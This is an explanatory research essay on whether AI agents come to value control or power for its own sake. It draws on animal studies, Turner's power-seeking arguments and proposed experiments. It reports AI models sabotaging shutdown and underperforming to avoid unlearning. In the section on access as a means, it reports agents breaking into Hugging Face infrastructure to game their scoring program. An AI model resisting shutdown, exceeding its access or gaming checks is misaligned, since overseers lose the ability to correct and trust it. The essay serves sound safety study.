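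In 1972, Watson and Ramey hung mobiles over the cribs of eight-week-old babies for ten minutes a day over two weeks. For some babies, the mobile turned when they pressed their heads against a special pillow. For others, it turned by itself or stayed still. The babies who could turn the mobile pressed more as the days passed, and their mothers reported that they smiled and cooed. At eight weeks, a baby has had little chance to learn that control brings food or comfort, so this pleasure is some of the best evidence that control is an unlearned reward.

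The experiment is not conclusive, because these babies may have enjoyed working out how the mobile behaved, or being able to predict when it would turn. The babies also never got to choose between a mobile they controlled and one they did not.

Leotti and colleagues cite a related finding that four-month-olds got upset when a reward stopped depending on their actions, even though it kept coming. They take this as a sign that the need for control is present at birth or soon after, before a child can absorb cultural ideas about autonomy. Four-month-olds are too young to have absorbed such ideas, but these infants had just learned that their actions brought the reward. When their actions stopped bringing it, they could also no longer predict it, and an unexpected change can be upsetting in itself.

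Researchers can arrange an animal's entire early life. In 1973, Joffe, Rawson and Mulick raised rats in cages where pressing levers brought food and water and changed the lighting. Yoked rats got the same food, water and lighting changes but had no control over them. In an unfamiliar open space, the rats that had grown up with control explored more and defecated less, which researchers take as a sign of less fear.

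Mineka, Gunnar and Champoux (1986) gave some infant rhesus monkeys levers and similar devices that they could work for food, water and treats. Yoked monkeys received the same rewards whenever the first group earned them, but had no control over them. When tested later, the monkeys raised with control got used to a frightening mechanical toy faster and explored a new playroom more. They also coped more actively with some separations from their companions.

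These experiments show that control can be good for a young animal, because the yoked animals received the same food and treats. They don't show that the animals wanted control, since an animal can benefit from something without wanting it. Much of the evidence in Englund and Cronin's review also shows only that control is beneficial. For example, monkeys that could stop an unpleasant noise had about as much of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood as monkeys that never heard it, while monkeys that could not stop it had more. Polar bears with access to private dens paced less and played more, although they spent only 2% more of their time in the dens.

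With a small addition, the rearing experiments could also test preference. The experimenter could let the grown animals move between two compartments, one where levers deliver treats and one where the same treats arrive unprompted. If the preference for control is learned from reward, the animals raised with control should favour the compartment with levers from the start, and the yoked animals should not. If control is an intrinsic reward, the yoked animals should also come to favour that compartment once they have learned what the levers do.

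The experimenter would have to give the yoked animals plenty of time and make sure they tried the levers. Because their actions had no effect when they were young, they might not try the levers on their own, and the experimenter could mistake this for not liking control.

### Why evolution might make control rewarding

If yoked animals did come to prefer the levers, the preference would be inborn, or at least not a product of earlier rewards for control. It might still exist because control is useful. Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg (2010) used simulated learners to show how this could happen. They kept apart two things that are easy to run together, the reward that a learner learns from and its fitness, meaning how well it does by evolution's standard. They then looked for the reward function r whose learners did best on average:

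r\* = argmax E[fitness over a lifetime of learning from r]

In one of their simulations, a learner moved around a grid with two boxes that could hold food, and its fitness depended only on how much food it ate. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the learner's life. A learner rewarded only for eating had no reason to open them then. The best reward function also rewarded opening boxes, so learners with that function were already in the habit of opening them when the food arrived.

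During the first half of life, these learners would pass any test for an intrinsic reward. They kept opening boxes that had never contained food, so they could not have learned to do so by being fed, and they did not foresee that food would come. Yet opening boxes was rewarding only because it eventually led to food.

The simulation is evidence that selection can favour such a reward, but not that people or monkeys have one for control. Opening boxes is a particular action, whereas control is a feature of many situations. Evolution might also have produced good planning or fast learning instead of a reward for control. But if control helped ancestors find food or cope with danger, a reward for it could have spread in the same way. Leotti and colleagues suggest one such benefit, that a sense of control reduces an animal's response to stress.

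An inborn reward for control would therefore still be related to usefulness, even though the individual had not learned it. If control stopped being useful, natural selection would take many generations to remove the reward.

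## How training could make an AI agent value control

Evolution may have given animals a reward for control, but developers choose what to reward an AI agent for and can leave control out. The agent could still learn to favour control, as the casino player did, because control helped it earn other rewards.

Suppose developers train a software agent to look up records for a company with four databases. The agent begins each task by opening either a full account, which reaches all four databases, or a limited account, which reaches only one. The record it needs is equally likely to be in any of the four. The agent gets a reward of 1 for finding the record and no reward for opening either account.

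### From a task reward to a preference for access

At first the agent opens accounts at random. It always finds the record when it opens the full account, but only a quarter of the time when it opens the limited one. Temporal-difference learning passes these results back to the moment just after the agent opens an account, so the full account gets a value of 1 and the limited account a value of 0.25.

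If the agent stored a separate value for every situation, this premium of 0.75 would apply only at this company. A neural network instead estimates value from features that many situations share. In a very simple version, the feature x is 1 when the agent has wide access and 0 otherwise:

V = w₀ + w₁x

w₁ ← w₁ + α × prediction error × x

The weight w₁ rises whenever wide access leads to more reward than the network predicted. By the end of training, w₀ is 0.25 and w₁ is 0.75. At a new company, the network adds the same 0.75 for a full account, even if a limited account gives the agent every record it will ever need. The website of the AI Safety Book calls this *intrinsification*: an AI starts to value conditions that often accompanied success, whatever its original goals were.

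A network that also receives a description of the task can learn that the full account helps only when the limited account can't reach the record. It would then have no general preference for access.

### Where training stores the preference

Some agents estimate the value of each available action and take the one with the highest estimate. In these agents, the 0.75 is literally a cached value.

Other agents act from a *policy*, a network that turns a situation directly into probabilities for each action. Developers often train the policy alongside a value network called a *critic*. When an action turns out better than the critic predicted, training makes the policy more likely to repeat it. After training, the developers discard the critic, along with its prediction about full accounts. The policy still opens full accounts, but it need not contain any estimate of their value.

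A preference in a policy resembles a habit more than a cached value, and it responds differently when control stops paying. Suppose the policy opens the full account with probability P = 1/(1 + e^−θ), where θ is a number that training adjusts. In the simplest training method, the average change in θ per task is

α × P(1 − P) × (average reward with the full account − average reward with the limited account)

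Suppose P has reached 95% when the company moves all its records to the database that both accounts can reach. Both accounts now always succeed, so the last term is zero and further training leaves P at about 95%. In a value network, however, w₁ would fall to zero with further training because the limited account now works just as well. To remove the policy's preference, the developers would have to penalize use of the full account or add a training term that rewards varied choices.

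### What changes when the weights are frozen

Developers usually freeze an agent's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before they release it. A preference for control stored in those weights then can't fade, even if control stops bringing rewards. Watching for this fading, called extinction, therefore no longer shows whether the agent values control for itself or for the rewards it brought in the past.

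Freezing also makes the distinction itself less clear. Suppose a second agent's two accounts always worked equally well, but its developers gave it a bonus of 0.75 for opening the full one. Once frozen, it could have the same preference as the first agent, and even the same weights. Calling one preference cached and the other intrinsic would describe how the agents acquired them. The difference would matter again if training resumed with equally useful accounts and each agent's original rewards, because only the second agent would still get extra reward for opening the full account.

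For a frozen agent, it is more useful to distinguish a stored preference from a planned one. An agent that plans would stop opening full accounts once it had good evidence that they were useless.

A frozen agent may still learn within a session, from its notes or from the text it has processed. The forum discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* includes an objection based on *meta-learning*, in which training produces a network that itself runs a learning algorithm. Such an agent might give up full accounts after several had proved useless. But if nothing carried over, it would begin its next session with the preference at full strength.

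### Turner's argument about power

Alexander Turner (TurnTrout) makes a broader version of this argument in *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*. He is concerned with agents that acquire money, computing resources or copies of themselves, which is far more than a full account at one company.

His first two premises are that people will set up AI systems to complete tasks autonomously and reliably, and that doing so will strengthen whatever behaviour completes tasks reliably and extend it to new situations. He draws on his earlier essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which argues that rewarding an agent for picking up rubbish strengthens the routines that led to the reward, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it, but need not make the agent want the reward.

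The third premise is that many tasks involve seeking power. This is plausible for running a business or a research project, where an agent needs money and computing time, but less so for exercises in which the developers supply everything in advance. If every training task came with a full account, the agent could not learn that full accounts lead to more reward than limited ones. So power has to be useful, and the agent has to experience having different amounts of it.

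Turner's next two premises are that the agent will complete these tasks by seeking power, and that training will therefore repeatedly strengthen power-seeking. This follows if the agent discovers such strategies during training and the developers don't penalise them.

The argument depends most on its sixth premise. Turner thinks the strengthened circuits will likely prioritise power for the AI's own sake, and not only for the user's benefit, though in the Alignment Forum version he claims only a "decent chance" of this. The premise combines two claims that need separate support. The first is that the agent will seek power without checking whether it is useful, which could happen in the way the account example describes. The second is that the agent will seek power for itself instead of for its user. The example gives no reason to expect this, since the agent always used its access to do the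 company's work.

Turner's examples differ in what they require of the agent. An agent that reserves slightly too much computing time "just in case" needs only a stored preference for resources. One that moves some of a user's earnings into its own Bitcoin wallet must also distinguish its own resources from the user's. In his most worrying case, an agent copies itself to other computers and justifies this as a way to serve the user better. He thinks the agent might sincerely believe this and need not have any long-term plan against people.

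He compares this to sycophancy in chatbots. He hypothesizes that training strengthens the habit of echoing people's beliefs because people approve of answers that do so. The comparison makes it more plausible that training can strengthen an unwanted means to reward. But echoing beliefs may still win approval after training, so sycophancy doesn't show that a means can persist after it stops being useful.

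### Is this different from ordinary usefulness?

Turner predicts that agents built within three years will be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals. He also predicts that they will seek power in unfamiliar situations in ways that don't seem to belong to a larger plan.

In a comment on the forum version, the pseudonymous writer gwern objected that both predictions already seem true and that any flexible agent should behave this way. An agent that faces many unpredictable tasks does well to keep some savings or buy spare computing time, even if it can't say what they are for. People buy insurance for the same reason. He added that every agent has to stop deliberating at some level and act. For example, a muscle contracts when a nerve signals it to, and the movement serves a purpose even though the muscle does no reasoning.

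According to another reader's paraphrase, Turner replied that gwern had misread him. In this paraphrase, the circuits are only parts of the agent, and the whole agent wants power, but not as part of a larger plan. Gwern said he did not understand this reply. A different reader thought the argument still described a useful strategy, plus the possibility that an agent might overuse it because it had worked so often.

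Gwern is right that the two predictions don't distinguish between the explanations. An agent can acquire spare computing time as a sensible precaution, even without a detailed plan, or because of a stored preference. But the explanations predict different behavior when extra power is plainly useless and acquiring it has a downside. An agent that buys insurance because it expects accidents should stop when it learns that none can happen, while an agent with a stored preference might keep buying it.

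Turner also points out that ordinary feedback during training won't distinguish between the two motives. An agent that wants power for its own sake and one that wants it temporarily for the task can take the same steps and get the same result, so both earn the same reward. He therefore favours feedback based on the network's internal activity.

### When the reward itself includes control

So far the developers have kept access out of the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) explains that developers could include it by accident if they learned the reward from people's choices.

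A common method infers rewards from people's comparisons of short sequences of an agent's behaviour. Like the route comparisons described earlier, it works only if people ignore what usually comes next. But somebody who watches an agent open a full account may prefer that sequence because she expects the account to be useful later. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps and take the future into account, the method learns each situation's value, plus a constant, instead of its reward. The agent is then rewarded for reaching situations that people wanted as a means to something else.

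The main example has three situations, which could be called waiting, preparing and reaching the goal. Waiting earns nothing, preparing earns a reward of −1 and reaching the goal earns a large reward, say 20. The agent can keep preparing indefinitely. Reaching the goal sends it back to waiting, where each attempt to leave succeeds with a probability of, say, 1 in 100. A full cycle therefore takes 102 steps on average, and going for the goal each time earns (20 − 1)/102, or about 0.19 per step.

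Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives preparation +1 instead of −1. Under this reward, going for the goal earns 21/102, or about 0.21, per step, whereas staying in preparation earns 1 per step, so the agent prepares forever. Under the true reward, it loses 1 on every step, which is the worst possible result.

The repaid bonuses described earlier could not cause this, because an agent gains nothing from them by staying in the same situation. According to Marklund and colleagues, the mistake is dangerous when the agent can't often reach the situations with the highest reward but can often be in situations that have high value and below-average reward. Access to an account easily fits the second condition, since an agent can usually keep the account without using it. Their proof of severe harm covers only the three-situation example, and they say their definition of the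 mistake is probably too strict for real systems.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Before Turner wrote about learned motives, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

Suppose that an agent can either shut down for good or enter a hub, from which it can go to a red room or a blue room and stay there. Long-run rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to shutdown, the red room and the blue room in six ways. Shutdown is best in two of them and a room is best in the other four, so entering the hub is optimal for most assignments. The theorems use "most" in this sense, counting the ways the same rewards can be rearranged.

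Turner and colleagues define the power of a situation s as

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. V\* is the value of s to an agent that acts optimally, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front converts a discounted total into an average per step. If the reward of each place is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 0.5. The hub has a power of 0.667, which is the average of the larger of two such numbers.

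In these proofs, the agent enters the hub because the place with the highest reward lies beyond it, not because it values having options for their own sake. If shutdown had the highest reward, the agent would shut down. In the terms used here, the hub has planned value. The theorems also cover only optimal behaviour in environments with finitely many situations, and Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

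The theorems do bear on what an agent might learn. Suppose a value network has no information about the current task, and training starts the agent in every situation equally often for each task. If the agent acts optimally, the network will learn the average of V\* over the training tasks, which is nearly the same quantity as power in the formula above. So the theorems help to explain why situations with many options often precede reward. An agent could develop a stored preference for such situations from that pattern, but the theorems don't show that it will.

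Turner later added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an earlier post on these results, calling the post correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it treats reward unrealistically. He has a higher opinion of his follow-up paper with Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which does not assume optimal behaviour. It shows that similar tendencies arise in many decision-makers whose choices can be redirected by changing a setting, such as the reward function.

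### Thorstad's objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that the theorems don't support fears of an AI catastrophe. He notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To justify those fears, an argument would have to show that agents want power strongly enough to override everything else they care about. Turner and colleagues mostly argue for a different claim, that agents will avoid shutdown.

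Thorstad also questions whether counting states predicts what an agent will do. Suppose the designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states in which the agent does harmless things like counting sheep and which it can never leave. In the example above, a Dreamland of eight states would contain the best of the ten possible end points in 80% of reward assignments, so most agents would choose to go there. If that is right, the danger is easy to avoid. If a sophisticated agent would instead treat all the sheep-counting states as alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to whether it would enter Dreamland, and also to whether it would avoid shutdown.

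His third objection is that rearranged rewards reveal little about any actual agent. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street and abhors robbing her. Swapping the two values is mathematically trivial, but his upbringing could not easily have led him to value the robbery and abhor the help. The theorems contain no model of how an agent learns its values. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), he made the related complaint that the theorems ignore the judgement designers use when they choose rewards.

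These are good objections to treating the theorems as forecasts, but they are weaker against the idea of a stored preference. That idea depends on which situations led to reward in training, not on how many situations there are. An agent that never earned anything in Dreamland would have learned no value for it. Thorstad's point about strength still applies, however, because a habit of opening full accounts is much weaker than a motive for taking over the world.

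### Why store what one could work out?

A capable agent might not need to store a value for control. If it can work out when access is useful, it can open the full account for those tasks and the limited account for the rest. A planner with accurate beliefs would do at least as well as an agent with a general preference for control, and better wherever access has a downside.

Thorstad makes a similar point about an agent in a simple game that learned to collect keys for opening chests, then kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. He doubts that a system trained on most of human knowledge would make this mistake, since any current language model can explain what is wrong with it. That is a reason to expect fewer such errors from capable agents. But people often keep habits they know are bad, and if training has directly strengthened an action, an agent may take it just as often even if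 it can correctly explain why the action is a mistake.

The main reason to store values is that planning takes a lot of computation. An agent with ten possible actions at each step has a million sequences to consider if it looks six steps ahead, whereas a stored value takes a single calculation. Many planners therefore search only a few steps and use a stored estimate for what lies beyond. Such an agent could notice that the record it needs now is in the shared database, yet still open the full account because its stored estimate of the value of wide access for later tasks is high. Its planning would be competent but would rely on an old value for control.

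An agent could save computation by storing a blanket preference for control, but a compact rule such as "request access when the task needs it" would also save computation. Which of the two training produces depends on the tasks.

### Training conditions that matter

Suppose that the full account improves the chance of success only in some tasks, that both accounts always succeed in the others, and that opening the full account may carry a cost. If the value network can't tell the tasks apart, its premium for the full account will be 0.75 times the share of tasks in which it helps, minus the cost:

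| Share of tasks in which the full account helps | Cost of opening it | Learned premium |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.375 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 0.2 | −0.05 |

Tasks in which extra control is useless shrink the premium, but a policy trained on the same mixture could still learn to open the full account almost every time. Those tasks don't push the policy either way, while the 20% in which extra control is useful keep pushing it towards the full account. With a penalty of 0.2 for extra control, the average push reverses and the policy learns to open the limited account. Developers who want to prevent a stored preference therefore need tasks in which extra control reduces reward, not just tasks in which it makes no difference.

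The agent should also be able to recognise those tasks. If it can, it can learn to open the full account where the gain of 0.75 exceeds the penalty and the limited account elsewhere, as a planner would. If it can't, a penalty may only turn a blanket preference for access into a blanket aversion, and the agent will then fail at tasks that need the full account.

Other conditions affect how attractive it is to store a value. Planning is harder when there are long delays between gaining access and using it or when computation is tightly limited, and easier when the agent has clear information about what each task requires. If the agent never chooses between more and less access during training, its rewards give it no direct reason to prefer either, although it might still carry over a preference from another kind of control that did vary.

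## Testing whether a trained AI agent values control for itself

A developer can run tests on an AI agent that nobody could run on a person. She knows exactly what training rewarded, because she wrote the reward. She can copy the agent, give each copy a different history, and switch off learning so that a test doesn't change the preference it measures. She can also inspect the numbers inside the network. The hard part is distinguishing between a stored preference, a plan, and a mistake.

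### Collecting keys that open nothing

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play a video game in mazes with keys and chests. The agents earned a reward for opening a chest, which used up a key, but not for picking up keys. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, and the agents did no further learning during the test.

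A key gives the agent a little control, since it opens a chest that would otherwise stay shut. Once the agent has a key for every chest, more keys add no control. Yet the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which delayed their reward. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which were displayed in a corner of the screen.

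Like Mill's miser, the agents pursued a means, in this case keys, after it had stopped being useful. They never received a reward for collecting keys, so an intrinsic reward for keys can't explain this. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to pursue keys more easily because they came across keys more often than they earned rewards.

But the agents may not have valued keys. Picking up every key was the right thing to do in the training mazes, and comparing the number of keys with the number of chests would have gained the agents nothing, so they may never have learned to do it. Their attempts to reach the displayed keys also look more like an error of perception than a desire for keys, because the display only shows keys the agent already holds. Langosco and colleagues accept that other goals could explain their agents' behaviour. They also didn't continue training in the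 test mazes, so the experiment can't show how quickly the hoarding would have faded.

Inspecting the network can mislead too. In another of their games, the agent earned a reward for reaching a coin, which in training was always beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level. The critic, the network that predicts value during training, gave its highest values to positions at that wall, whether or not a coin was there. The researchers then let the agent pass through the wall. All 114 times it got there, it kept going right, leaving the position the critic rated highest. Anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have expected it to stop. Similarly, a critic that assigns high value to having many options doesn't prove that the agent will seek them.

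*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) later measured how many counterexamples it takes to prevent the hoarding. It used a similar game in which most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the counterexamples had 10 keys and 3 chests. With standard training, agents did badly on the counterexamples until these made up about 10% of training. If the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and 1% of levels penalize hoarding, an agent that always hoards loses at most 0.01 per level on average. Training may not be precise enough to correct such a small loss.

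The researchers also tried methods that favour levels with high *regret*, the gap between the reward an agent gets and the most it could have got. Hoarding causes high regret where keys are plentiful, so the agent practises on those levels more often. When a program calculated the best possible reward exactly, the most advanced method worked even if only one level in 100,000 of the original mix was a counterexample. When the method had to estimate the best possible reward from the agent's past results, it did worse in this game than standard training. Agents rarely happened to do well on the counterexamples, so the method underestimated how much more reward they could have got.

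We learn more from these results about how to prevent the hoarding than about why it happens, because extra counterexamples would help both an agent that valued keys and one that had never learned to compare keys with chests.

### Resisting shutdown

An agent that is switched off can't affect anything, so staying on is a basic form of control. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. Some models sabotaged the shutdown. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, in which resistance depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow the shutdown was.

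The interpretability team behind Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025) ran a similar experiment to find out why. They tested the model Gemini 2.5 Pro about 1,000 times in each condition, and counted it as complying only if it asked for the next problem at once:

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to allow it | 84% |
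| Clear instruction that shutdown takes priority over the maths | 100% |
| The same instruction, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied every time in the last three conditions.

The last condition works like devaluation. Once the model has submitted its answers, it no longer needs to stay on for the task, and the resistance disappears, as expected if staying on had only planned value. The two conditions with a clear priority are weaker evidence, because staying on would still have helped the model finish the maths. The instruction may have outweighed any value staying on had for the model.

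Even in the last condition, the model had an instruction to shut down, which could hide a mild stored preference. Google DeepMind accepts that its results don't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation. A more sensitive test would let a model that has finished its work choose, without instructions, whether to end the session or leave it running. The model also often doubted that the situation was real. In the condition with a warning but no clear priority, it wondered in 89% of the non-compliant runs whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

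A reader commented that the models had still recognised that staying on is useful for many goals, and merely cared more about following instructions. One of the investigators replied that a narrower explanation was enough: a model resists because shutdown would interrupt its current task. He distinguished this from a general tendency to preserve itself that training might have left behind. In this report's terms, the first is a planned value and the second would be a stored one. The experiment gives little reason to believe the models have the stored value, but the reader's concern remains, because a planner will seek control whenever control serves its goal.

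Changing a prompt can also change more than the experimenter intends. Gerson and Aditya, in *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026), describe a test that told models that scoring above 50% in arithmetic would lead to "unlearning" instead of deployment. DeepSeek R1 can score nearly 100%, but it scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs. Its written reasoning suggested that it had misread the instructions as a request for a low score, although the result looked like self-protection. When the researchers clarified the instructions, the share of runs with low scores fell to 4.2%. For o3, it fell from 31.6% to zero.

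They conclude that confusion fully explained the low scores. But their clarification also moved the warning to a list of past changes, with a note that models were not meant to see it. A model that cared about being deployed might then have paid less attention to the threat. *Why did my model do that*, a companion article, describes edits like this one as the most effective way to check an explanation, but warns that it can be hard to know what an edit altered.

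### Does it matter whether the act would work?

A planner should be less likely to attempt an act that can't succeed. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested twelve features of a situation that might lead a model to do something people would disapprove of, including whether the act could succeed. They ran 23 language models more than 600,000 times in 11 settings. In one setting, an assistant sorting messages for a chief executive could hide one that recommended discontinuing it.

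The researchers varied each feature independently. Whether the act would achieve anything made little difference. A stated goal and a conflict between the model's goal and people's goals mattered more. In 92% of the cases where these two features had a clear effect, they made unwanted behaviour more common.

We would expect an agent with a stored preference to act without regard to the result, as a heavily trained rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. But imitation could produce the same behaviour. AI systems in fiction often resist being replaced, and a model can continue such a story without working out whether resistance would succeed. Järviniemi and colleagues think that prominent elements of the story may influence models more than consequences do.

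The researchers also give reasons for caution. Their prompts often described conflicts at length but gave only hints about whether an act would work, so models may have missed the hints. Some models recognised that they were being tested. The researchers had also adjusted the settings to make unwanted behaviour more common, which may have encouraged models to play a role.

### When agents gain access as a means

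In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained access to much of its infrastructure. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found a more specific motive in the agents' written reasoning than wanting access for its own sake, though the extent of the access might suggest that motive. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

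The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it into passing them. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scoring program, and it was the main motive for about 60. About 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

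So most of the agents seem to have sought access as a means, but this doesn't rule out a stored preference for it. Of the same 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login details, and 44 were exploring opportunistically. Wijk and colleagues report that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them. These agents may have been taking a reasonable gamble, acting on a stored preference for access, or imitating human hackers.

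One agent that had coordinated much of the earlier cheating seemed to lose interest when others found no link between Hugging Face and the software the agent had to exploit. A planner would do the same, but the agent's record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time. The figures for motives are also provisional, because AI agents classified the reasoning and the investigators did not check the classifications in detail.

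Researchers could repeat the situation in a sealed simulation and tell some copies how the scorer works before they start. If those copies showed no interest in breaking in, the others had probably wanted information about the scorer. If they broke in just as often, wanting that information would not explain the break-ins.

### A hub that stops being useful

A fuller test would adapt the three-group protocol used with people by giving one group of agents an explicit bonus for control. The version below is an illustration, not a completed study.

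Each round, the agent chooses between a hub and a corridor. The hub has exits to four rooms, and the corridor leads to only one of them. One of the four rooms contains a reward of 1. Going through the hub is a detour that subtracts 0.2 from the agent's reward.

All copies first learn to use a map that marks the reward. In half of the practice rounds, only the hub leads to the reward. In the other half, a barrier closes the hub and the corridor leads there instead.

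The developer then divides the copies into three groups and stops marking the reward on the map, so each copy doesn't see where the reward is until it has chosen a route. The developer keeps a few practice rounds so that the copies don't forget how to use the map.

| Group | Location of the reward | Average through the hub | Average through the corridor | Learned premium for the hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
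| Useful hub | Any of the four rooms, equally often | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Useless hub | The room that both routes reach | 0.80 | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| Hub bonus of 0.75 | The room that both routes reach | 1.55 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

For the test, the developer freezes the copies and again marks the reward on the map, in the room that both routes reach. Going through the hub is therefore a detour with no benefit. Suppose the copies' choices are noisy enough that they enter the hub 94% of the time when its premium is 0.55 and 27% of the time when it is −0.20. The useful-hub group should then enter the hub 94% of the time if it has a stored preference, like the bonus group, but only 27% of the time if it plans, like the useless-hub group. The developer includes the bonus group to check that the test can detect a preference.

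The developer then resumes training with the reward in the same place and sends the copies down both routes equally often. With a learning rate of 0.05, the stored premiums would change as follows:

| Further visits to each route | Useful-hub group | Bonus group, if the bonus continues | Bonus group, if the bonus stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
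| 50 | −0.14 | 0.55 | −0.14 |
| 100 | −0.20 | 0.55 | −0.20 |

Once the bonus stops, the preference it created fades exactly like one learned from the hub's usefulness.

An agent that stores a policy instead of values may change much more slowly. Under the policy rule described earlier, with a learning rate of 0.1, a policy that enters the hub 95% of the time would take about 1,240 rounds to fall to 50%. One that enters it 99% of the time would take about 5,400, because it tries the corridor less often. A preference that lasts for several hundred rounds is therefore weak evidence of a continuing reward.

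The main possible results would mean different things:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The useful-hub group avoids the hub as soon as the map shows it is useless | Planned value |
| The useful-hub group enters the useless hub at first, then gradually stops | Stored value or habit |
| The useful-hub group still enters it after many thousands of costly rounds | Very slow learning, or a reward the developer overlooked |
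| Even the useless-hub group prefers the hub | A preference from before the experiment |
| The useful-hub group tries to enter the hub when the map shows it is closed | Failure to use the map |

If Turner is right about how training strengthens power-seeking, the useful-hub group should enter the useless hub at first. But poor generalisation could also produce this result, as in the key game. A copy that avoids a closed hub can use the map to some extent, but it may not notice when both routes reach the reward. The developer could train another set of useful-hub copies with some rounds that teach them to compare the routes. Those rounds would also weaken a stored preference, so she would need to use only a few and compare the new set with the original.

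The copies may also have learned to like hubs or exits instead of control. To check, the developer can build a hub whose four exits all lead to the same room. A copy that likes this hub as much as the original hub doesn't value control itself.

The researcher should train perhaps 20 copies per group, each with different random events during training. A thousand test rounds with one copy would measure that copy's preference precisely, but they wouldn't show whether the same training history usually produces that preference.

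A language model might also choose a "hub with four exits" by imitating what a person in a story would do, since people write a lot about keeping their options open. All three groups would have been trained on the same text before the experiment, so that text alone can't explain a difference between them. But the useful-hub group might have learned during the experiment to play a character who likes having options.

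The developer could therefore vary the wording and the control independently, as Järviniemi and colleagues did with their features. Some copies of the agent would read about exits and freedom, while others would choose between two plainly labelled office forms. Under each wording, the choice would give real control to some copies and none to others. If the copies preferred real control under both wordings, even when it was useless and they had to give something up for it, that would be evidence of a stored value for control. If they preferred whatever sounded like freedom, even when every option led to the same result, imitation would be the better explanation.
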